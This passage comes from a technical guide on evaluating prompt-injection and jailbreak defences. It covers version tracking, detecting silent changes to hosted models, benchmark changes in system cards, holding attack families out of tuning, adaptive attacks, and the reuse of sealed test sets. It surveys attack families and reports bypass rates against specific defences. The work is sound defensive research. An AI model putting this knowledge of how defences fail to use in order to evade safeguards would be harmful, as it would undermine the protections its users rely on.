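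If engineers update defence A during the evaluation, the attacks test A together with the people who maintain it. The engineers have to write down beforehand who may change the defence, how often, and what they can see of the attacks. If A is being compared with defence B, B's team needs the same number of working hours and the same access to B's logs. Otherwise, one defence may do better only because its team had more time or information to improve it.

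As with defences that depend on history, each campaign counts as one result. Repeating a campaign is harder than restoring a mailbox because people can't forget the last one, so the company needs either new engineers for each campaign or an agreement that later campaigns measure a more experienced team. The useful results are the share of campaigns in which a message leaks within 60 days, the time from the first leak to the fix, and the number of attempts the attacker then needs to get back in. A defence that breaks easily but recovers within an hour may lose fewer messages than one that holds for a month and then stays broken.

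The engineers should still record each version and when it came into use. They can report that "A, updated weekly by two engineers" lost a message in six of 20 campaigns, but that figure isn't a result for version 1 or for the version running at the end.

Some filters update themselves by learning from the attacks they block. A version of such a filter consists of its learning program and starting data, and the engineers restore both before each campaign.

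### When a hosted model changes without notice

All this assumes that the engineers know when a defence has changed. B's assistant and its outgoing checker may both run on a provider's servers. Providers typically offer endpoints pinned to a version, which are supposed to serve the same model every time, but users cannot check this directly.

In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. In the same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed. At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

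A cheap way to detect such changes uses the probabilities from which a model picks each next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these numbers. They do this several times at each of two dates. For each of the $n$ tokens that appear in the replies, they take the average log probability on the first date, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and on the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, and calculate the average gap:

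$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The numbers vary a little even when the model has not changed, partly because the server processes each request together with other users' requests. To allow for this, the researchers shuffle the replies between the two dates many times and count how often chance produces a gap as large as $S$. In tests on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking once an hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares whole answers.

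The researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, and 34 of these affected models with open weights, where users might expect more stability. The average rate was 0.86 changes a year per endpoint, so there is about a 6% chance that an endpoint will change during a four-week test. The rate ranged from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year at Fireworks.

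Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers flagged only large jumps, so false alarms are probably rare, but they may well have missed smaller changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. This hardly matters for a security test, because either can alter the defence's behaviour and so create a new version.

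The bigger limitation is that many services don't return probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints did so on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. A later method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", which are prompts that leave the model almost evenly split between two possible first tokens. If $\delta$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two tokens and $T$ is the temperature, the model picks the first with probability

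$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

When two tokens have equal scores, the model picks each with a probability of 50%. Suppose a small change to the model raises the difference between their scores, $\delta$, to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises only to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%, which a tester can notice by sending the same prompt a few dozen times. An ordinary prompt doesn't reveal the change, because one token is so far ahead that the model picks it every time, before and after.

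To find border inputs, the tester sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most commercial services, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. Chauvin and colleagues report that the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods and detects changes about as well as methods that need probabilities.

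A provider may also send only some requests to a different model, perhaps to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this case. Harmless changes in how a provider runs a model, such as a different temperature or default system prompt, tend to shift all the answers together, whereas substitution adds individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. If the model's weights are public, testers can compare the service with their own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison, which uses ordinary-looking queries to make it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and answer it with the real model.

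None of these methods was designed to monitor a whole defence. If the provider puts a new injection filter in front of B's model, the letter "x" and most border inputs will still pass through. The engineers should also send a fixed set of saved attack e-mails and ordinary mail at the beginning and end of each session, and compare the results. This comparison detects only fairly large changes, because the assistant's behaviour varies even when the defence stays the same.

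If a check fails, the engineers don't know which version answered each attempt since the last good check. They should set those attempts aside and start a new record. If they check every hour, they lose an hour's work, but if they check only at the end, they may lose the whole test.

### When the test changes

Testers change their attackers, scenarios and judges too, and the effect on the results can be larger than that of a new defence. The computer-use test that Anthropic ran with Shade is a good example. Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, so the test had no room left to show improvement. For the next model, Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker, and Anthropic published results with both. These are the rates without reasoning or added safeguards, after one attempt and within 200:

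| Model | Old attacker: 1 | Old attacker: 200 | New attacker: 1 | New attacker: 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.71% | 28.6% | 35.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 7.14% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 4.6 looks four times as robust as Opus 4.5 within 200 attempts under the old attacker, but the two look equally robust under the new one. On a single attempt, the new attacker succeeds about 50 times as often as the old one against Opus 4.5, but less often against Sonnet 4.5, so old results cannot be converted into new ones. Comparing a new model with an old one under the new attacker therefore requires testing the old model again.

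Figures from different system cards can make a later model look weaker because the test got harder. In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, the Shade attacker breached none of the coding scenarios within 200 attempts. In the card for Opus 5, it breached 23 of 40 against the later Opus 4.8. The attacker was probably newer too, because it had trained on Sonnet 4.6, which isn't among the models in the earlier card. In the browser test, the share of scenarios breached rose from 2% for Opus 4.6 to 63% for Opus 4.8, both with reasoning on and no safeguards. But Anthropic also changed that test between the two cards, from 389 scenarios attacked by its own program to 129 attacked by professional testers. These figures can't show whether Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 4.6.

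Anthropic has also retired an entire benchmark, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART), which used attacks that contestants had refined in a public arena. The Decoder's rates for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% within 1 attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100 come from ART.

Those three numbers should be labelled with the types of attack they cover. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for injections in outside content and another that adds direct attacks by the user. Gray Swan and Anthropic later corrected errors in the grading, and Anthropic's next card reports an attack success rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts for Opus 4.5, counting only injections in outside content. The Decoder doesn't say which mixture of attacks its figures cover, so the difference between 63.0% and 16.5% can't be attributed to the grading corrections, and it doesn't mean that the model improved.

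By the time of Sonnet 5, Claude models had scored close to the best possible on ART for several releases, and the benchmark could no longer distinguish one from the next. Anthropic announced that it was retiring ART and reported the results one last time alongside those from its replacement, the benchmark of 1,130 contest injections described earlier. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios instead of 19, adds coding and computer use, and allows up to 15 attempts instead of 100.

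Reporting both benchmarks in one card was the right way to make the change, because readers can check whether the two rank the same models alike. They still can't convert a score on one benchmark into a score on the other, so Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts on the new benchmark can't be compared directly with Opus 4.5's 63.0% within 100 attempts on ART.

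## Keeping some attack families out of tuning

In the invented test of A's two versions, the new filter stopped nearly every e-mail that its developers had seen, but a fresh attacker breached almost as many scenarios as before. The engineers can detect this problem earlier by withholding some attacks from the developers and testing the finished defence on those attacks. How much they learn depends on which attacks they withhold.

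### Why a random split leaks

The usual machine-learning method of shuffling the examples, training on 80% of them and testing on the rest works badly for attacks, because people and programs produce attacks in batches. Suppose 1,000 attack e-mails were built from 200 templates, with five variants each. After a random split, a test e-mail comes from a template the defence hasn't seen only if the other four variants are also in the test set. This happens about 0.2% of the time, so a filter that had only memorised the templates would get an almost perfect score.

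Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much a detector's results depend on having seen an attack family before. MTK, the detector that examines a model's internal activity, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. One of the attack families, SAA, combines a fixed template with an optimised string of characters at the end. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts. The researchers then replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts built like SAA, and MTK caught 100%. None of the new references appeared in the test, so MTK had learned the construction rather than the individual prompts. When they swapped in 200 ordinary harmful requests instead, the rate stayed at 0.2%.

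A random split of the SAA prompts would have put that construction in both the tuning and test sets. The test result would have been close to the 100%, while a company facing SAA for the first time would have got the 0.2%.

### Where one family ends

As a practical test, two attacks work on the same principle, and so belong to one family, if repairing the weakness behind one would also stop the other. For the mailbox, e-mails impersonating the IT department and e-mails impersonating the user's manager belong together because both rely on false authority. An instruction split across three e-mails belongs to a different family, because a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect it, however well it recognises false authority.

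Some attack families are harder to separate. Attacks with different names should stay together if they share a template. They may also share source data, because many researchers take harmful requests from the same public lists and wrap them in different attacks. A detector can then recognise the request without having learned anything about the wrapping. MTK's references include 100 requests from one such list, AdvBench, and Tehabsim and colleagues' enlarged SAA test has 520 from the same list, so some almost certainly appear in both. The overlap can't have helped MTK much, because it caught only 0.7% of the enlarged test on Llama 3, but a detector that relied more on topics could have gained a lot.

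The most difficult disputes are over whether attacks written by different models belong to the same family. Tehabsim and colleagues count twelve families, but three of them use the same method, persuasive rewording, carried out by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Grouped by how they work, these three are one family. But in tests on Llama 2, MTK caught 30 of the 44 prompts that GPT-4 wrote and only 9 of the 37 that Llama 2 wrote. The prompts Llama 2 wrote were also the hardest of the three sets to catch on the three other models tested. Evidently, a defence that works against a method when one model writes the prompts can fail when another model writes them.

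The safest split keeps all attacks that might be related on the same side. The engineers can link any two attacks that share a template, a list of requests or a generating model, and then keep each linked group together. If this links the entire collection, perhaps because every attack uses the same requests, they need to write new requests for the families they plan to hold out. If A's developers train on e-mails that the engineers' own attacking program wrote, its output is a family they have seen, and the final test needs a different attacking model.

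### A split into three

Developers use attacks for more than training. They also use them to decide how long to train, which model to build on and which version to release. A family that influences any of these choices is no longer unseen, even if the defence never trained on it. The engineers therefore need three groups of families, and three sets of ordinary mail to go with them:

| Purpose | Attack families | Ordinary mail |
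|---|---|---|
| Training | Open instructions, false authority, instructions disguised as part of the user's task | Departments 1–4 |
| Choosing settings and thresholds | Encoded or translated instructions, strings optimised by a program | Departments 5–6 |
| Final test, sealed until then | Instructions split across e-mails, instructions hidden in attachments | Departments 7–8 |

The engineers should choose at random, before development starts, which attack families to keep out of tuning. If the developers pick the families themselves, they might pick ones they expect their defence to handle well.

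For a comparison, the same attack families must be new to both A and B. The engineers can arrange this if they supervise the training of both defences, but not if A's filter comes from a supplier that keeps its training data secret. The underlying language models present the same problem. Developers have probably trained newer models on well-known jailbreaks, as the results for persona templates in the CASCADE tests suggested, so a published family may not be new to a model even if nobody in the company has used it. For such filters and models, the engineers can rely only on families devised after the tested version was released.

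Ordinary mail also needs to be separated by source, because a detector can mistake anything unfamiliar for an attack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows this with JailDAM, a detector for models that read both text and images, which was trained only on harmless inputs. In the original test, 95% of its alarms were real attacks. When the researchers added harmless inputs from new fields, such as questions about medical images, the share fell to 57%. Testing on a random split of the familiar harmless data would not have revealed this weakness.

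### Leaving out one family at a time

Two sealed families are a small sample. During development, the engineers can get more evidence from the other five by leaving out each in turn:

1. Write down the families before training anything, so that nobody can redraw the boundaries after seeing the results.
2. Set one family aside. Search the remaining attacks for near-duplicates of it and delete them. These include the same text with different spacing or names, the same template with another request, and the same request in another template. A program that scores similarity in meaning can find candidates, but somebody should read the closest pairs.
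3. Train the defence from scratch on the remaining families, keeping at least one of these back for choosing the settings.
4. Set the threshold on ordinary mail that played no part in training, for instance so that the filter blocks 1% of it. Then freeze the defence.
5. Run the family that was set aside, along with ordinary mail from other departments, and record both the share of attacks stopped and the share of mail blocked.
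6. Return the family to the collection and start again with the next one.

This produces five defences, and the company will install none of them, so the results apply to the training method rather than to any one version. The version for release can train on all three training families, with the other two again used to choose its settings. It is tested against the two sealed families only once, at the end.

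The engineers should report the lowest detection rate beside the average. With thresholds set for about 5% false alarms, MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on Llama 3, averaged over Tehabsim and colleagues' twelve families. But an attacker who can choose will use SAA, and MTK caught 0.2% of SAA attacks. The average also depends on how the engineers group the families. Merging the three persuasive-rewording families into one raises it to 76.9% and leaves the lowest rate unchanged.

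The average can also mask drops in detection. Adding the SAA-like references raised detection of SAA on Llama 3 but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut that average from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA itself fell from 43.8% to 32.4%. A developer who patches a detector against one family therefore has to retest all the others.

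The lowest rate needs some caution, because the lowest of several measurements is partly bad luck, and small families are the most likely to come last by chance. One of the twelve families has only 19 prompts. MTK caught seven of them on Mistral, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 59%. The 0.2% detection rate for SAA clearly reflects a real gap, because it comes from 500 prompts and SAA stayed almost undetected when the researchers built it around 850 different requests.

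### How new were the unseen families?

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive recent result. It presents AdvGuard, a system that detects users who try to make a model reveal its hidden system prompt. The researchers left each of four attack families out of tuning in turn. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family, and 99.90% for the family with the lowest detection rate, with no false alarms.

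Each of the four families is a published attack tool. One paraphrases its questions, another optimises them on a substitute model, another uses an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and the last mutates earlier prompts. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. The part under test is a classifier that examines the resulting network, and it receives only the strength of each link and which links meet at the same query, not the text. All four tools send long series of similar queries, so their networks may be much alike even though the tools write attacks in different ways.

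The result is good evidence that AdvGuard detects persistent rephrasing, whichever tool does it, but weak evidence about attackers who work differently, such as one who succeeds with a single question or whose questions have little in common. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss very short sessions and highly varied queries. They expect evasion to be difficult because a successful attacker usually has to refine earlier questions, but they did not test this.

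The test was also easier than AdvGuard's real task because it used ready-made networks, half of them attacks. When the researchers mixed attack queries into ordinary traffic and ran the whole system, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of them, depending on the attack and the traffic.

Four families are very few, even if they are as different as possible. By the calculation for tests in which no attack succeeds, good results on four randomly chosen families can't rule out that half of all families would get past the defence. Testing more prompts from the same four tools would not change this.

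Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, used more varied attacks and published enough detail to show how much the variety matters. Their defence strengthens or weakens the output of 20% of a language model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, without changing the model's weights. They trained it on 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones from a single attack family, then tested it on nine kinds of attack. Averaged over five models, it rejected 96.4% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests, 98.3% after training on jailbreaks written by people and 97.2% after training on GCG, which optimises a string of characters.

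Those averages include the family used in training, though leaving it out lowers them by less than half a point. A bigger problem is that six of the nine attacks, including GCG, search for strings of characters in related ways, and one is simply GCG optimised on several requests and models at once. After training on GCG alone, the defence faces five close relatives. Grouping the published results by working principle gives a better idea of how it handles new ones:

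| Attacks not used in training | Rejected with no defence | Rejected after training on GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Five other methods that optimise strings | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 57.2% | 93.7% |
| PAIR, where a language model writes and refines the jailbreak | 48.9% | 92.3% |

Training on GCG stopped 93% of the related attacks that had previously got through, and 85% of the attacks in each of the other two groups. The lowest single result was 83.4%, for PAIR against DeepSeek. So the defence generalises to attacks that work on different principles, though less completely than its average suggests. This makes sense because the training reinforces refusals that the model already gives to some harmful requests, and those refusals don't depend on any one attack.

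The split was not quite clean, because Obidov and colleagues had chosen their settings using examples of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG. Even when they trained on only one of these, the other two had influenced the defence through those settings. PAIR had no influence on the defence, so the result for PAIR is the most convincing.

MTK's harmful references were mostly plain harmful requests, so the twelve jailbreak families were new to it even though Tehabsim and colleagues did not leave out one family at a time. These families are the most varied in the three studies, and include translation into Zulu, splitting a request into parts and prompts collected from real users. MTK's results are also by far the worst of the three. Variety probably explains part of this, but the defences and success measures differ too much to attribute it to variety alone.

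The vision-language study gives a more direct example of a truly different attack family. Its detectors, trained on several kinds of attack, failed on conversations that start innocently and become harmful over several turns. Detection improved sharply with five to ten examples of such conversations. This is encouraging for a company that can add examples quickly, but the first few attacks would have got through.

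### What only an adaptive attacker tests

The attacks in a sealed family are new to the defence, but the people who wrote them chose their methods before the defence existed or without looking at it. In Tehabsim and colleagues' study, the attacker only submits published jailbreaks. Nayan and colleagues ran two of their attack tools against the working system, so the tools could respond to its refusals. Exact leaks of the system prompt fell from 73–95% of cases to at most 1%. However, nobody redesigned either tool to make its queries look unrelated, which is what an attacker who had read about AdvGuard would try first.

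Obidov and colleagues tested the same kind of defence, trained only on plain harmful requests, against both old and adaptive attacks, which allows a fairly clean comparison. GCG and PAIR prompts that had apparently been developed on the undefended models got past it 5.3% of the time, averaged over both attacks and five models. When GCG and PAIR targeted the defended models directly, the rate rose to 14.8%. For GCG against DeepSeek, it rose from 7% to 29%. Neither attack family was used in training in either test, so the increase comes from the attacker's adaptation.

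Nasr and colleagues found a far larger gap for defences trained on known attacks. Meta SecAlign let through 2% of attacks from a static set and 96% from an adaptive search. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, but Obidov and colleagues ran standard attack programs against their own defence, so the 14.8% doesn't show that AttentionSwitch would do better against tailored attacks.

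A static test samples attacks without regard to the defence, so it will hardly ever reveal a weakness that affects one wording in 10,000. An adaptive attacker searches for that wording and then reuses it. Setting aside more attack families broadens the static test but doesn't add this kind of search.

Held-out families can show whether a defence works beyond the kinds of attack it was trained on, which an adaptive test can't. If B stops 95% of attacks from the families it trained on but only 40% from the held-out ones, its developers have mostly taught it to recognise particular attacks. An adaptive attacker might breach B in every scenario, which would show that B is weak but not why. Attacking programs also tend to repeat the same methods. If a program always sends a single e-mail, it will never reveal that B fails when instructions arrive in three parts, but a held-out family might.

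The engineers can combine the two tests by letting the adaptive attacker start from a few examples from a sealed family, given in the same form for A and B. This tests how the defences cope with an attacker who takes an unfamiliar idea and improves it. If the engineers can run only one test and expect determined attackers, they should choose the adaptive one. Good results on held-out families alone show only that a defence can handle existing attacks, including some its developers didn't know.

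### How a sealed set wears out

Suppose defence B fails on instructions split across e-mails. Its developers hear about this, change B and ask for another test. After several rounds, B will do well on the sealed families, even if nobody trained it on them.

Part of the improvement is luck. If 20 versions of B each have a true breach rate of 20% and the team tests them all on the same 100 sealed scenarios, the lowest measured rate will be about 13% on average, assuming that chance affects each version separately. If the team keeps the version with that rate, the figure will be too low because the team used the test to choose, even though it never saw a sealed attack.

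Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly random threshold, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added and counts this against a budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new held-out data.

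Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for public competitions in *The Ladder*. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so competitors can't learn from tiny changes. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, they prove that the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

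Neither method fits the mailbox very well. With 100 scenarios, $1/n^{1/3}$ is 0.22, so the Ladder's guarantee allows an error of more than 20 percentage points. The reusable holdout assumes that training and held-out data come from the same population. Sealed families deliberately come from a different one, so the answers from the training and held-out data would often differ, which would soon use up the budget.

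The underlying idea is still useful, which is to reveal as little as possible at each test. If the developers learn only whether B passed, five tests can lead them to at most 31 different versions, because each answer sends them down one of two paths. If they learn the exact number of breaches out of 100, there are 101 possible answers each time and about 105 million possible versions. A standard worst-case bound then gives the margin of error at 95% confidence for 100 independent scenarios:

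| What the developers learn from five tests | Largest likely underestimate of the breach rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing until a single final test | 12 points |
| Pass or fail each time | 18 points |
| Exact number of breaches each time | 33 points |

Real developers don't exploit every path, so the actual error is usually much smaller. The table also assumes that they learn nothing except the stated answers, and in security this is the assumption most likely to fail. A competent developer can work out what to repair from one sentence, such as "it fails when the instruction is split across e-mails". The repair is good for the product, but afterwards results on that attack family no longer show how B handles something new. Adding noise to the scores doesn't help once the developer knows the principle behind the attack.

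The engineers should decide in advance how many times anyone may run the test on the sealed attack families, preferably once for each release. They should log each run in the version record, with the date, the result and who saw it, so that later readers can tell whether "3% on sealed families" came from the first run or the ninth.

An outside custodian can hold the sealed attacks, run them and return only a pass or fail against a limit agreed beforehand, such as no family above 10%. The custodian should not gain from a good result and should treat A and B alike. If B runs on its provider's servers, the custodian needs an agreement that the provider won't keep or study the test traffic. Otherwise, the first test would reveal the attacks to the provider.

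When the developers need to know why a defence failed, the custodian can open the family to both teams and move it to the training group. The engineers then need a replacement. They can pay people who haven't seen the old families to invent new ones, or collect methods published after the versions under test were frozen. The custodian can also use new families to check whether repeated use has made the sealed set less reliable. To do this, the custodian picks an old sealed family and a new one that succeed equally often against an undefended assistant, and runs both against B. If B stops far more attacks from the old family, its past results on the sealed set were probably too good.
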